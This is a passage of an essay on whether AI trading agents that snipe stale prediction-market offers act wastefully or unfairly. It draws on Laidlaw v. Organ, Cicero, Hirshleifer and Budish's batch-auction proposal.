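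That leaves common-sense expectations, which differ from one market to another. Regular traders in Polymarket's five-minute contracts surely expect to meet bots, but someone who trades three or four times a month, as the average casual address in Armani's data did, may not. So consent does much less to justify profiting from a newcomer than from a professional market maker. A plain warning on the order screen would easily fix part of the problem. Its main use would be to persuade Ruth not to leave offers standing, since it would not make her any faster.

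Defenders can also answer anyone who thinks such trades should not stand with Barnett's argument that an excuse for escaping an agreement can't be valid if it would apply to almost every agreement. Every seller runs the risk that the buyer would have paid more, so discovering this afterwards can't undo a sale. Likewise, if a trader could undo a trade because the other side was quicker, few trades on an order book would be safe. Barnett's principle doesn't rule out a narrower complaint, only about offers that public news had made stale seconds earlier. It also doesn't prevent an exchange or a developer from stopping such trades before they happen.

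### The tobacco and the treaty

*Laidlaw et al. v. Organ*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1817, involved a complaint like Ruth's. On the night of February 18, 1815, three men brought news to New Orleans from the British fleet that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty. The wartime naval blockade had been holding down the price of tobacco. One of the men published the news in a handbill at eight the next morning. Before that, the brother of another had told a merchant named Hector Organ. The brother had a one-third share in the profits of Organ's next purchase.

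Soon after sunrise, Organ called on Peter Laidlaw & Co., with whom he had bargained the evening before over 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. The firm's Francis Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ apparently said nothing, and Girault sold him the tobacco for $7,544.69. The handbill was probably already out by the time Girault delivered the bill, between eight and nine. The price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50 per cent, adding $2,300 to $3,800 to the value of Organ's purchase, and the firm took the tobacco back by force.

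Organ's lawyer, Francis Scott Key, told the Supreme Court that his client had done nothing worse than "rising earlier in the morning", and called the equality that the sellers wanted "romantic". Their lawyer, Charles Ingersoll, answered that the messengers had kept the news to themselves until it was too late for the seller to protect himself. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. He wrote that a contrary rule would be hard to keep within limits "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties", but that neither side may say or do anything to deceive the other. The Court sent the case back for a new trial because the trial judge had ordered the jury to find for Organ without letting it consider whether he had deceived the sellers.

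In some ways the agent has a better case than Organ. The agent traded on public news, while Organ got his through a private connection. Nobody asked the agent anything, and traders can't ask questions through an order book. But Girault had a warning that Ruth did not. Organ turned up in person at sunrise on a Sunday wanting to close a deal, so Girault had reason to be suspicious and could have waited an hour.

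The official report includes a long note on a question Cicero raised. A merchant reaches Rhodes during a famine with a cargo of corn, knowing that many more ships are close behind. May he sell at the famine price without mentioning them? The note quotes the French jurist Robert Pothier, who reported that most writers on natural law said yes, because the profit rewarded the merchant for reaching the market first and risking his cargo. Pothier agreed that no court should interfere, but he was uneasy about the merchant's conscience when the coming fall in price was large, certain and very near. If corn sells today for 100 livres and the merchant knows it will fetch 20 in two days, Pothier did not see how he could sincerely regard it as worth 100. An agent that snipes also relies on a price change that is almost certain, and only seconds away, but the merchant had at least brought corn to people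 who needed it.

Courts don't always let a buyer profit from a seller's mistake. In *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*, Borden (2008) notes that courts have released building contractors from bids with arithmetic errors. He also describes a twelve-year-old who paid $12 for a baseball card he knew was worth $1,200. The case settled, but the law professor Andrew Kull has argued that the seller could probably have undone the sale. The contractors and the card shop never meant the prices they named, whereas Ruth meant hers when she posted it but no longer did when the agent bought.

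### Whether buying speed counts as learning something

The best-known modern argument for letting buyers like Organ stay silent comes from Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*. As Borden explains it, if the law made buyers disclose what they had learned through a deliberate search, the profit would go to the seller, and buyers would stop searching for information that is useful to everyone. People don't need that incentive to come across information by chance, so Kronman would make them disclose it. Organ's news is hard to classify, since he seems to have got it from a man who wanted a share of the proceeds.

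Kronman's argument justifies protecting spending that produces information. Speed looks like a deliberate investment, since somebody paid for the model and the data feed and wrote the program, but the money that buys the last few seconds produces no information. A public body produced the two o'clock announcement and gave it to everyone at once. If every agent had to wait five seconds, the announcement would still come out at the same moment with the same words. Hirshleifer (1971) distinguishes discovery from foreknowledge, which means learning early what everyone will soon know. Those who call speed profits wasteful build on that distinction.

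Other things agents do fit Kronman's argument well. An agent that reads the filings in a thousand court cases and finds a settlement nobody has noticed has searched deliberately, and his rule would let it keep what it found. The agent that digests the forty-page ruling has also produced a conclusion about what the ruling means.

A defender might add that the agent that sniped Ruth had also prepared, by working out in advance that the announcement would make her contract worth $0.60. But Ruth could see that too, and she spent her four seconds reading and clicking. Making an agent wait before acting on a headline would remove its profit, but that would only remove the incentive to be quick. The agent with the court filings would lose no money by waiting five seconds unless a rival had found the same settlement, so it would still have reason to search. However, searchers also compete. If one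 agent waits and its rivals don't, it may lose the profit from what it found, which would give it less reason to look.

The incentive argument also can't rule out deception on its own. According to Borden, Saul Levmore extended Kronman's reasoning in 1982, arguing that the law should sometimes let a searcher lie when an honest answer would ruin the searcher's profit. A trader could defend spoofing on similar grounds, as a way of hiding what research had revealed. Anyone who defends fast agents by pointing to incentives therefore has to add Marshall's ban on deception as a separate premise.

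Barnett defends Organ differently. He argues that even a trader who learned the news by luck spreads it by trading, because the purchase pushes up the price and people who never hear the news can learn from that. A duty to disclose would remove the reason to trade. He admits that *Laidlaw* is a hard case for this argument, since the news would have reached the market within hours whatever Organ did. He answers that shooting a man who is already falling from a skyscraper is still murder, and that in principle the amount of time at stake doesn't matter. Yet he concedes that a right to withhold information would do far less good if all such information reached everyone within hours anyway. Barnett thought that world a fantasy, and he was surely right about markets in general, but official announcements now reach everyone within seconds.

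Economic theory doesn't show that larger rewards for information are always better, even when the information is new. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, model traders who acquire private information before trading, and find that these traders spend too much on it under some conditions and too little under others. They also find that a policy based only on prices and on how much each trader trades, such as a simple tax on trades, cannot in general correct both the spending and the trading.

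## The case that speed profits are wasteful or unfair

People who object to the agent's purchase from Ruth may mean that money spent on being faster buys almost nothing useful to anybody, or that the agent treated Ruth badly. These are separate complaints, and a good reply to one doesn't answer the other. Two trading firms that spend heavily to race each other for a third firm's quotes may waste the money without wronging anyone, since all three understand the risks. An agent that snipes an amateur using software its owner already had wastes very little, but it may still be unfair to her.

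### Corn next year

Hirshleifer (1971) made the classic version of the waste argument in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. He distinguished discovery, which uncovers something nature would never reveal by itself, such as a physical law, from foreknowledge, which is early knowledge of something everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather. He argued that foreknowledge can enrich one person without making the community any better off.

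His example is a community of identical people who live on corn. Each has 100 units this year. Next year each will have 200 units if the weather is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn, each valid in only one kind of weather. A good-weather claim costs 0.3 units of this year's corn, and a bad-weather claim costs 0.5 because corn would be scarcer in bad weather.

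Suppose one woman learns for certain that the weather will be good. She knows her claims on 80 units of bad-weather corn are worthless, so she sells them for 40 units of this year's corn. With those she buys 133 good-weather claims, which give her 333 units next year instead of 200. The harvest is no bigger, so the extra comes from her neighbours. If the whole community hears the news at once, the price of bad-weather claims drops to zero and everyone ends up with 200 units, just as if they had heard nothing. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for this news, although any one member would pay a lot to hear it alone.

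News can do some good when people are able to act on it. Hirshleifer next let each person give up one unit of this year's corn for an extra 2.5 units next year, but only in one kind of weather, which they must choose in advance. Without news, everyone chooses bad weather, because bad-weather corn fetches more. This is how things stand if the weather then turns out good:

| Who knew in advance | Corn of a person who knew | Extra corn grown, per person |
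|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (everyone has 200) | none |
| Everybody | 202.5 | 2.5 |
| One woman | 337.5 | none |

Early public news is worth 2.5 units per person, because everyone switches to the right investment. If only one person hears it, she gains 137.5 units, 55 times as much. Instead of switching, she does better to keep investing for bad weather and sell the useless claims before their price falls.

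Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts come close to the version without investment, because hardly anyone plans a business around bitcoin's price five minutes from now. Contracts on interest rates or elections could guide real decisions, so early news about those may have some social value. But an official announcement reaches the people making those decisions whether or not an agent has traded on it.

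The definitions also apply to what agents learn by reading. The agent that digests the forty-page ruling in twenty seconds has foreknowledge, because careful readers would all understand it by half past two, nearly half an hour later. The agent that finds an unnoticed settlement among a thousand court files has made a discovery, because perhaps nobody else would have looked.

Hirshleifer assumed that markets adjust instantly and at no cost, so prices in his model are never temporarily wrong. Correcting wrong prices is the main service that defenders claim for fast traders. The corn example shows that a large profit is not evidence of a useful service, but it can't be used to measure how small the service is.

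### The price of coming first

Hirshleifer's woman got her news free. When people can buy the news a little sooner, some of the profit goes on the buying. Suppose two firms run agents that compete for snipes like Ruth's, worth $8 each. With ordinary equipment each wins half the races and averages $4. A faster data feed costs $3 per race, and a firm that has one always beats a firm that doesn't. One firm's average earnings are then:

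| | Rival keeps the ordinary feed | Rival buys the faster feed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the ordinary feed | $4 | $0 |
| Firm buys the faster feed | $5 | $1 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm earns a dollar more by buying the feed. So both firms buy, each earns $1, and together they spend $6 of the $8 on feeds. A third firm would stay out, because it would win one race in three, for an average of $2.67, and would pay $3 for its feed. If the new feeds let firms snipe a tenth of a second sooner, and ordinary customers trade sixty contracts a minute, the feeds prevent less than a cent of mispricing.

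Quebec's Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, an advisory body, describes the same trap in *Enjeux éthiques liés au trading haute fréquence* (2016), arguing that firms would all gain by ending the race but each has to keep spending because trading is continuous and the winner takes everything. The commission also worries that rising costs will leave fewer competitors. In its English summary, *Ethical issues of high-frequency trading* (2017), it asks regulators to consider slowing trading slightly.

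Retail agents spend far less on speed than trading firms do, but they can duplicate each other's work on a large scale. If a thousand agents each spend 20 cents reading the same ruling, their owners pay $200 in total for a price change that one agent could have produced for 20 cents. However, competitors in every industry duplicate each other's work, as two bakeries on the same street do, so a critic needs some way to tell ordinary competition from waste.

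### The pension fund and the spoiling of news

A 2022 essay in business ethics argues against Angel and McCabe's view that speed is morally neutral. In its example, a pension fund wants 500,000 shares at $19.83 and sends orders to four exchanges at once. A fast trader sees the order arrive at the nearest exchange, gets to the other three first and buys 300,000 shares there. The trader then sells them to the fund at $19.84, making $3,000.

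Hayek praised arbitrageurs for connecting separate markets, but the fund's own order already connects these four. The price would have risen without the trader, just slightly later. The essay contrasts this with Thales of Miletus, who, as Aristotle tells it, foresaw a large olive harvest and hired all the oil presses cheaply in winter. Thales could have been wrong, so his bet added a forecast to the price of presses. The essay argues that the fast trader takes no such risk, because a large order is bound to push up the price. That is slightly overstated, since the trader infers the rest of the order from its first part, and an agent that guessed wrong in the earlier example lost $4. But the guess is about the next few thousandths of a second, and the price will soon reflect the order anyway.

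The essay's test for waste draws on the philosopher Hillel Steiner. He presumes that people should disclose what they know, because informed people choose better, but he allows exceptions when the information was costly to find. Nobody would fly over a farm looking for minerals if they then had to tell the farmer what they found. The essay adds that if the flight costs more than the minerals are worth, the search is wasteful and the searcher has a weaker claim to keep quiet. The essay's example, which it calls low-latency trading, does badly on this test because it buys fractions of a second at great expense.

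The essay doesn't describe the trader as deceitful. The sellers had posted their offers before the fund's order arrived, so the trader can't have tricked them into posting. The essay also offers little sympathy for the fund, which knew about its own order before anyone else did and is complaining that the rest of the market found out too quickly. Ruth's position is different, because she had no secret to protect and was trying to cancel.

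The essay then qualifies the charge of waste with an argument from John Locke, who held that people may take from nature as much as they can use before it spoils, and that letting goods spoil wrongs others who could have used them. News of the fund's order spoils in a fraction of a second, because nobody can trade on it once the price has moved. By this argument, a trader fast enough to use the news wastes nothing, so the speed that made the practice look wasteful also excuses it. This defense doesn't cover a trader who pays for the same cables but arrives late and lets the news spoil.

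The essay defends this narrow idea of waste by pointing to a problem with the broader one. If people waste money whenever they could have put it to better use, almost all spending is waste. Peter Singer describes a donor, Julia, who found shopping maddening because the money for every ice cream could have gone toward a child's vaccination. She solved the problem by giving away half the household's income and spending the rest freely, but her principle gave her no reason to choose half. Anyone who calls fast trading *too* wasteful must also defend a threshold. Locke's rule needs no threshold, but it is harsh where it applies. The essay suggests that the rule could justify refusing new cables to firms unlikely to win, or even taking assets from firms that are persistently too slow.

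Locke's rule doesn't resolve Hirshleifer's complaint, though. In the race between two equal firms, each firm's news goes unused half the time, however fast both become, and the $6 is spent either way. Locke's rule also counts any profit as a use, whereas Hirshleifer argued that a profitable use may benefit nobody else. The rule gives odd results when applied to agents. A retail agent that pays for live data but arrives after prices have settled would be wasteful, while the agent that beat Ruth would not.

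The essay concludes that low-latency trading lies somewhere between strictly permissible and strictly impermissible, and that speed is not morally neutral. It finds the danger of sudden crashes hard to attribute to the practice. In May 2010 US share prices fell about 9% within minutes, but they recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. The essay also limits its verdict to low-latency trading. Futures arbitrage, which carries price changes from futures markets to slower ones, is just as much a race, but the essay argues that it does more good because it brings separate markets into line. It treats the speed part of news trading the same way, since that also helps prices adjust quickly. On that view, the agent that sniped Ruth is less objectionable than the trader who beat the pension fund. Yet the price of her contract would have adjusted within seconds anyway, and the essay makes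 the same objection to the trader who beat the pension fund.

### Looking for a hidden order

Waste may be a reason to change a market, but it gives the person on the other side of a trade no particular reason to complain. Gamper (2016) argues in *Is high frequency trading fair?*, a working paper from the National University of Singapore, that order anticipation may well be inefficient but is generally not unfair.

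Gamper's reasoning depends on why a fund's buying pushes the price up. If the order just uses up the cheapest offers, the rise has nothing to do with the fund's research, and the fund has no special claim to the money. If instead other traders take a large order as a sign that the buyer knows something, a fast trader who spots it profits from the fund's research. Gamper compares this trader to an antique dealer who has learned to tell art experts from ordinary customers. He thinks this is fair too, because the fund has been hiding how much it is buying. Exchanges allow "iceberg" orders, which show only a small part of their true size, and regulators make exceptions to their transparency rules for these orders on the ground that this makes markets work better. Gamper argues that funds relying on this justification can't deny it to traders who try to detect the hidden orders.

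Ruth displayed her whole offer, so this defence doesn't cover sniping her. But another of Gamper's criteria doesn't help her much. He holds that people have a better claim to profits they have worked for than to profits that fall to them by chance, and she did nothing to cause the jump in her contracts' value. Neither did the agent's principal, though Ruth at least owned the contracts.

Gamper condemns co-location, the renting of space for a trader's computer beside the exchange's own, because it helps traders only by putting them ahead of others. If every trader rented a space, nobody would be ahead, yet all would keep paying for fear of falling behind. A tool for forecasting companies' earnings is different, because traders would benefit from it even if everyone had one. The same distinction applies to what trading agents do. If everyone had an agent that could interpret court rulings,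 prices would reflect the rulings sooner and more people could rely on them. But if all agents reacted in 300 milliseconds, somebody would still come first and the rest would have gained nothing.

That comparison counts against paying for pure speed, but it mostly repeats the waste argument. Gamper's claim that co-location is unfair also depends on the principle that all market participants should have access to the same information. He thinks an exchange breaches this principle when it gives some traders its data first. But the agent and Ruth received the announcement at the same moment.

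The Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie is more critical of order anticipation than Gamper is. It argues that the practice raises costs for savers and pensioners, drives funds to private venues that don't display orders, and discourages research because others take some of the profit. It also considers it a breach of integrity to post small orders to probe for a large one, since they give the false impression that the trader wants to trade. Gamper replies that the prober is ready to honour those orders, unlike a spoofer, who means to cancel. He seems right, since someone who sells a hundred shares to a prober gets the price shown on the screen.

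The commission mostly asks questions about speed itself. It asks whether equal access to information requires that everyone receive it at the same time or only that the exchange send it at the same time, and whether it is unfair to process information faster when the equipment is expensive. The French report goes a little further. It calls an information advantage that comes from research and analysis acceptable and desirable, but says one that comes from communications technology can be unfair. Language-model agents don't fit neatly into either category, because their lead often comes from doing analysis at a speed that only technology makes possible. The commission left so much open partly because it found the research on fast trading's effects thin and partly funded by the financial industry.

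### The merchant at Rhodes

The complaint that a better-placed trader wrongs the other party is much older than electronic markets. In *De Officiis* (44 BC, translated by Walter Miller in 1913), Cicero has two Stoic philosophers dispute whether a corn merchant selling at Rhodes must tell buyers that more ships are coming. Diogenes of Babylon holds that a seller must declare whatever defects the law requires, but may otherwise stay silent and get the best price he can without lying. He says that keeping quiet isn't the same as concealing, since nobody has to tell other people everything they would be glad to know. His pupil Antipater answers that the merchant must tell the Rhodians, because people have a duty to serve the common good.

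Cicero rules against the merchant. He defines concealment as keeping others ignorant, for your own profit, of something you know and they would benefit from knowing. By this definition, the agent concealed nothing from Ruth about the two o'clock announcement, because she was reading it at the time. The forty-page ruling is different, because within a minute the agent has information that Ruth would very much like to have, and it buys from her before she has finished the third page.

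If Cicero's rule condemns the agent, it also condemns a lawyer who trades on court rulings, reads this one in ten minutes and buys from Ruth while she is still reading it. It would also condemn anyone who trades on research without publishing it first, because the rule concerns what one side knows and the other doesn't, regardless of how quickly they learned it or whether one of them is a machine. Those who accept Kronman's case for rewarding deliberate searches will side with Diogenes.

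Elsewhere in the same book, Cicero says that profiting by another person's loss is more contrary to nature than poverty or even death. By that standard, the $8 seems wrong. But he also approves the Stoic Chrysippus's saying that a runner should strain to win the race but must not trip or push a rival. So within a contest, one person may gain by another's loss as long as nobody cheats.

Quote stuffing, which means flooding an exchange with orders and cancellations to slow other people's computers, is the closest thing in a market to tripping a rival in a race. The 2022 essay partly excuses low-latency trading but condemns quote stuffing, because the stuffer aims to make other people's efforts useless. An agent that clogged the exchange to delay Ruth's cancellation would wrong her, as would a person who did the same. Sniping looks more like running fast. Ruth can still object that she never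 knew she was in a race, but that is the argument about consent, and it also applies to fast people.

### A limit nobody can train away

Ruth might accept losing to a quicker person but still resent losing to a machine. An amateur can improve with practice, but nobody can learn to read a headline and click in 300 milliseconds, because just reacting to a signal takes about 200. On this view the agent exploits her, meaning that it takes unfair advantage of a weakness she shares with every other human.

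A professional named Marek, watching a news feed with one finger on the buy key, takes Ruth's contracts after a second and a half. She loses the same $8, and she had no more chance of beating him that afternoon than of beating the agent. She might have matched him after years of practice, but she trades from a laptop in her spare time and was never going to get that fast. If it is wrong to profit from a gap that she can't close in time, Marek's trade is wrong too.

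Sport offers one reason to treat them differently. Cyclists can't enter a marathon, however fairly they ride, because a marathon is meant to find the best runner. The commission's principle of merit is somewhat similar. It says traders should gain or lose according to their work, effort and skill, and the commission cites a comparison of investing to bridge, where skill wins out over time. Marek's quick hands have some merit in this sense, while the agent's owner may have done nothing but subscribe. But markets exist to let people trade at sensible prices, not to find out who clicks fastest, so by that standard Marek's 1.5 seconds are worth no more than the agent's 0.3.

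Ruth can have a program cancel her offers for her, but it would help less than she might hope. If nine agents as fast as her program are trying to accept her offer, the program will beat all nine only one time in ten.

The one real difference agents make to Ruth is that she loses more often. Suppose Marek is at his desk and watching her contract for one announcement in five. If nobody else is quick enough, good news costs her 20% of $8, or $1.60, on average. An agent can watch every contract on the exchange all the time, so the average cost rises to the full $8. No single trade is worse than the one she made with Marek, but she could afford to leave offers standing when fast traders were often looking elsewhere, and now she can't. A human professional does the same thing to fewer people, and Ruth's complaint is as much about the number of snipers as about whether they are people or agents.

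The word "exploitation" fits better when a trader seeks out inattentive people. An agent's owner could tell it to find offers that someone has probably forgotten, such as small orders at round prices left unchanged since the previous day, and to wait for news about those contracts. This strategy depends on particular people's inattention, whereas an ordinary sniper takes any stale offer, including a trading firm's. A person who searched the order book for forgotten offers would be doing the same wrong, though not in thousands of contracts at once.

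Many people object to this kind of opportunism even in ordinary shops. Gamper cites a survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels by $5 after a snowstorm. Like the shop's customers, who have nowhere else to go that morning, Ruth has no way out during her four seconds. However, the shop raises its price after the storm, while the agent pays the price Ruth was already asking. The survey supports some sympathy for her, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's owner should give the money back.

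### Not knowing that the buyer is a machine

An order book typically shows prices and quantities without names, so Ruth could not see that a program had bought her contracts, and she could not see Marek either. Some people will feel that she had a right to know about the program. If they don't also object to Marek's anonymity, they have to explain why it matters more that a buyer is a machine than that the buyer is a professional.

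Labels make sense in conversation because people confide in someone they take for a person and give weight to that person's sympathy or advice. Ruth confided nothing to her buyer and took no advice from it, and a label reading "automated" would have reached her with the trade, too late to help. Before posting, she would want to know how many fast traders watch this contract and how often they take offers after news. Nine traders like Marek would be bad for her, while an agent that takes four minutes to decide would be harmless. Labels could also hurt ordinary people who use agents. If other traders could pick out orders from a popular model and had learned its habits, they could trade ahead of it, as they do with a fund whose order they have spotted.

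Silence about being a machine is deception only if it causes a false belief that the other person relies on. Ruth posted her offer before the agent had decided anything, so it can't have misled her into posting. It would be different if the agent joined the discussion under the contract, posed as a hobbyist and assured people that the announcement would come a day late, because Ruth might then leave her offer standing. A human professional who posed as a novice for the same purpose would deceive her too, although he couldn't keep up the pretense with several hundred people at once.

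## The case for changing the market's rules

If the agent had left Ruth's offer alone, another trader watching the announcement would probably have taken it. Budish and colleagues attribute cases like hers to continuous matching, the practice of handling each order the instant it arrives, rather than to any trader. Because such an exchange must always process one message first, every piece of news creates a profit that some fast trader will take. On this view, blaming that trader achieves little, and the remedy is a market rule that removes the profit from being fastest.

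### Where the prize comes from

In the model, everyone can see what a contract is worth, and no trader has private information. Occasionally an ordinary customer arrives to trade, or news changes the value. N equally fast trading firms choose between posting an offer and waiting to snipe the firm that posts one. The full model has buyers, sellers and news of every size, but buyers and a single size of good news are enough to show the result.

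As before, s is the maker's margin over fair value, J is the jump in value, and n is the number of ordinary sales per jump. When the news arrives, the maker tries to cancel while the other N − 1 firms try to buy, and each of the N messages is equally likely to get there first. The maker therefore loses J − s with probability (N − 1) ÷ N, and its average earnings per jump are

n × s − [(N − 1) ÷ N] × (J − s).

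Each sniper earns (J − s) ÷ N on average. If posting paid more than sniping, snipers would start posting and undercut the margin. If it paid less, the maker would stop posting until the margin widened. Firms settle only when both roles pay the same, and setting the two amounts equal gives

n × s = J − s.

This is the same equation as the earlier one for a maker who loses every race. A fast maker avoids one snipe in N, but by posting a quote it gives up the one snipe in N that it would have won, so the two effects cancel out.

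With a jump of nine cents, eight ordinary sales per jump and orders of 100 contracts, the margin is again one cent, so ordinary buyers pay $8 in margin for each piece of news. If four firms compete, the maker loses an average of $6 of that to snipers and keeps $2, and each of the three snipers also averages $2. More firms will join, or the existing ones will buy faster equipment, until the cost of keeping up uses up these earnings, all of which come from ordinary buyers.

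Reaction time doesn't appear in the equation, so if every firm became ten times faster, the jump would be just as big and the prize would still be $8. The model does exaggerate sniping's share of the spread. It leaves out private information, so sniping accounts for the whole spread, whereas in the London share data it made up about a third.

Budish and colleagues also studied how the prize changed as trading got faster. They used millisecond records from 2005 to 2011 for two products that follow the S&P 500 index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a company's) traded in New York. Over an hour the two prices move almost in step, but over a millisecond their movements are nearly unrelated. Whenever one price has moved and the other hasn't, a trader can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk.

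"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (2015) examines brief price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund tracking the same index in New York. About 800 chances to profit from these gaps came up on an average day, worth roughly $75 million a year for this one pair. The median chance lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per contract hardly changed, and the number of chances rose and fell with market volatility. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between the two cities that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

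These records show price gaps, not what any firm earned from them, and both sides of the race were machines. Still, over seven years, competition made the opportunities shorter but not less profitable. Anyone who expects AI agents to compete away the profit from stale offers has to explain why that didn't happen here.

### Clearing orders together

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, each of which collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second. During the interval, traders can send, change and withdraw orders but cannot see anyone else's. When the interval ends, the exchange finds the price at which supply meets demand and executes every trade at that price. It then publishes the price and carries unfilled orders into the next auction.

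Suppose Ruth's exchange works this way and clears two seconds after the two o'clock announcement, before she has found the cancel button. Five orders are waiting.

| Trader | Order | Limit price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Sell 100 | $0.52 | Sells 100 |
| Professional maker, already updated | Sell 100 | $0.61 | No trade |
| First agent | Buy 60 | $0.59 | Buys 60 |
| Second agent | Buy 80 | $0.58 | Buys 40 |
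| Casual customer | Buy 40 | $0.55 | No trade |

To find the price, the exchange works out how many contracts people would buy and sell at each level.

| Price | Buyers want | Sellers offer | Contracts that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.52 | 180 | 100 | 100 |
| $0.55 | 180 | 100 | 100 |
| $0.58 | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| $0.59 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| $0.61 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

A hundred contracts could trade at $0.52, $0.55 or $0.58, but at the two lower prices some buyers who had offered more would not get all the contracts they wanted. The price therefore rises to $0.58, where the only buyer with an incomplete order is the second agent, which had offered no more than $0.58. If several buyers had bid exactly $0.58, they would have shared the last 40 contracts in proportion to the size of their orders. Ruth gets $58 for contracts worth $60, so being slow costs her $2 instead of $8.

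She got the other $6 because two agents wanted her contracts. Neither gained anything by being quicker, so they had to outbid each other, and with a few more bidders the price would have come close to $0.60. If only one agent had read the news and nobody else wanted to buy, it could have bought them all for $0.52 each. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2020), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, find in a theoretical model that faster trading can help because more snipers reach each auction in time and compete with one another. In their model, faster trading and longer intervals between auctions are alternative ways to narrow the spread. Neither helps much in a thin market where one agent is the only active trader.

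### News in the last moments

Speed still matters when news breaks just before a clearing. The agent needs 0.3 seconds to submit its bid, and Ruth needs four seconds to withdraw her offer. Her offer meets the agent's bid only if the exchange clears during the 3.7 seconds between the two. If one trader is g seconds faster than the other and the exchange clears every T seconds, the chance of this is g ÷ T, or certainty if g is longer than T.

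| Time between clearings | Two firms 0.0001 seconds apart | The agent and Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1 second | 0.01% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 0.001% | 37% |
| 1 minute | under 0.001% | 6% |
| 5 minutes | under 0.001% | 1% |

Auctions held at intervals of a second or less would nearly end the race between trading firms but give Ruth no extra time. Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013), a group at the University of Michigan, recommended such auctions in a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. They wrote that clearing every second would be virtually imperceptible to investors. That is a fair point in the proposal's favour, but Ruth could not cancel an order in so short an interval, so her only protection would be the bidding between agents.

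Much longer intervals between clearings suit people who are slow to trade. Feeding America, a network of US food banks, allocates donated food through daily rounds of sealed bids, so that food banks without the staff to watch an auction can compete. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a rule that protects such participants. Clearing every few minutes would probably work for a contract on next year's election, but it would not work for a five-minute bitcoin contract.

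### What a batch market gives up

Between clearings nobody trades, so no new price appears, and someone in a hurry to sell waits half the interval on average. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) treats this as the main objection to batching. Very short intervals leave some sniping and very long ones leave prices out of date, so the best interval is somewhere in between. Theoretical work by Du and Zhu (2017), which Aldridge reviews, suggests that the best interval depends on the kind of news. If news comes on a schedule, the market should clear about as often as the news arrives. If it comes at random, as most news does, the market should clear far more often than that, so that traders can respond.

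Aldridge has also built her own model, in which 20,000 simulated traders weigh the price they get against the time they wait. An ordinary exchange produced 52% more total benefit than a batch auction, and a dark pool, which hides its orders, did better still. The comparison depends on waiting and on what traders know about the queue. It is useful for measuring the drawbacks of batching, but the sniping losses that batching is meant to prevent need to be weighed separately.

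Wah and colleagues reach the opposite ranking in a simulation that does include a fast trader. The simulation has two exchanges, a public record of the best prices that arrives slightly late, and an infinitely fast arbitrageur that trades on any price difference between the exchanges. The arbitrageur took money from the other traders and reduced everyone's combined gains, including its own, because it caused trades that would have been better left undone. Replacing both exchanges with a single auction every second removed the arbitrageur's advantage and raised the combined gains, even after a steep penalty for delay.

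Part of that gain is unrelated to speed. Suppose a seller will accept $0.50, and a buyer who values the contract at $0.52 arrives a moment before one who values it at $0.60. Continuous matching sells to the first buyer, for a gain of two cents, while an auction collects both orders and sells to the second, for a gain of ten. But the simulated traders had private values for the contract and placed orders mechanically, so the result is weaker evidence about a market where people mostly disagree about what will happen.

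The best test with real money comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange ran on auctions for years. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. According to Aldridge, a study of that change found mixed effects on the accuracy of prices but better market quality overall. In 2020 the exchange replaced the auctions with continuous trading. For small and medium-sized companies, trading became cheaper, prices became more accurate, and the shares gained value. Price accuracy changed little for the largest companies. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more than before.

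Aldridge rightly takes this as evidence that batching delays prices most where information is scarcest. It is also the closest thing to evidence that someone like Ruth does better in a batch market, and both effects appeared in the same smaller companies. A regulator who cares most about accurate prices would have made the switch, but one who cares most about individual investors might not have. The benefit to individuals is uncertain for two reasons. The change came in March 2020, when the pandemic was making share prices volatile everywhere. And a five-second interval would have given someone as slow as Ruth time to cancel in only about a quarter of cases, so if batching did help individuals, it probably did so mainly by making fast traders bid against each other.

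### Getting exchanges and traders to use it

If an exchange adopts batching, traders in a hurry can go to rivals that still match orders continuously. Its auctions may then depend on those rivals for their prices, as Europe's periodic auctions for shares do. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere, and that about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. The European auctions are therefore poor evidence about a market that runs on batching alone.

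Wah and colleagues know of no economic reason why continuous markets and auction markets could not coexist, provided that regulators allow sealed orders and let brokers send customers' orders to the auctions. Some investors already prefer auctions when they have the choice. Chen and colleagues cite figures from Amsterdam, where the continuous order book's share of trading in large companies, excluding firms that trade for themselves, fell from 65% in 2020 to under 45% in 2025 as trading moved to the closing auction. But that auction happens only once a day and suits any fund that wants the official closing price, so its popularity may have little to do with speed.

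Exchanges also have a commercial reason to keep the current rules. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. An exchange that sells fast connections would make them worthless by adopting rules that remove the advantage of speed.

Traders would adapt to the auctions. Since nobody can see the other bids, there is no reward for bidding early, and waiting until the last instant lets a trader use the latest news. A program can time a last-instant bid to the millisecond, which a person can't do. Wah and colleagues argue that ending each interval at a random moment doesn't help, and a simple calculation supports them. If clearings come at unpredictable times averaging one a minute, the chance that one falls in the 3.7 seconds between the agent's reaction and Ruth's is still about 6%. A large buyer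 would also be tempted to bid for fewer contracts than it wants, because its own demand raises the price it pays for all of them.

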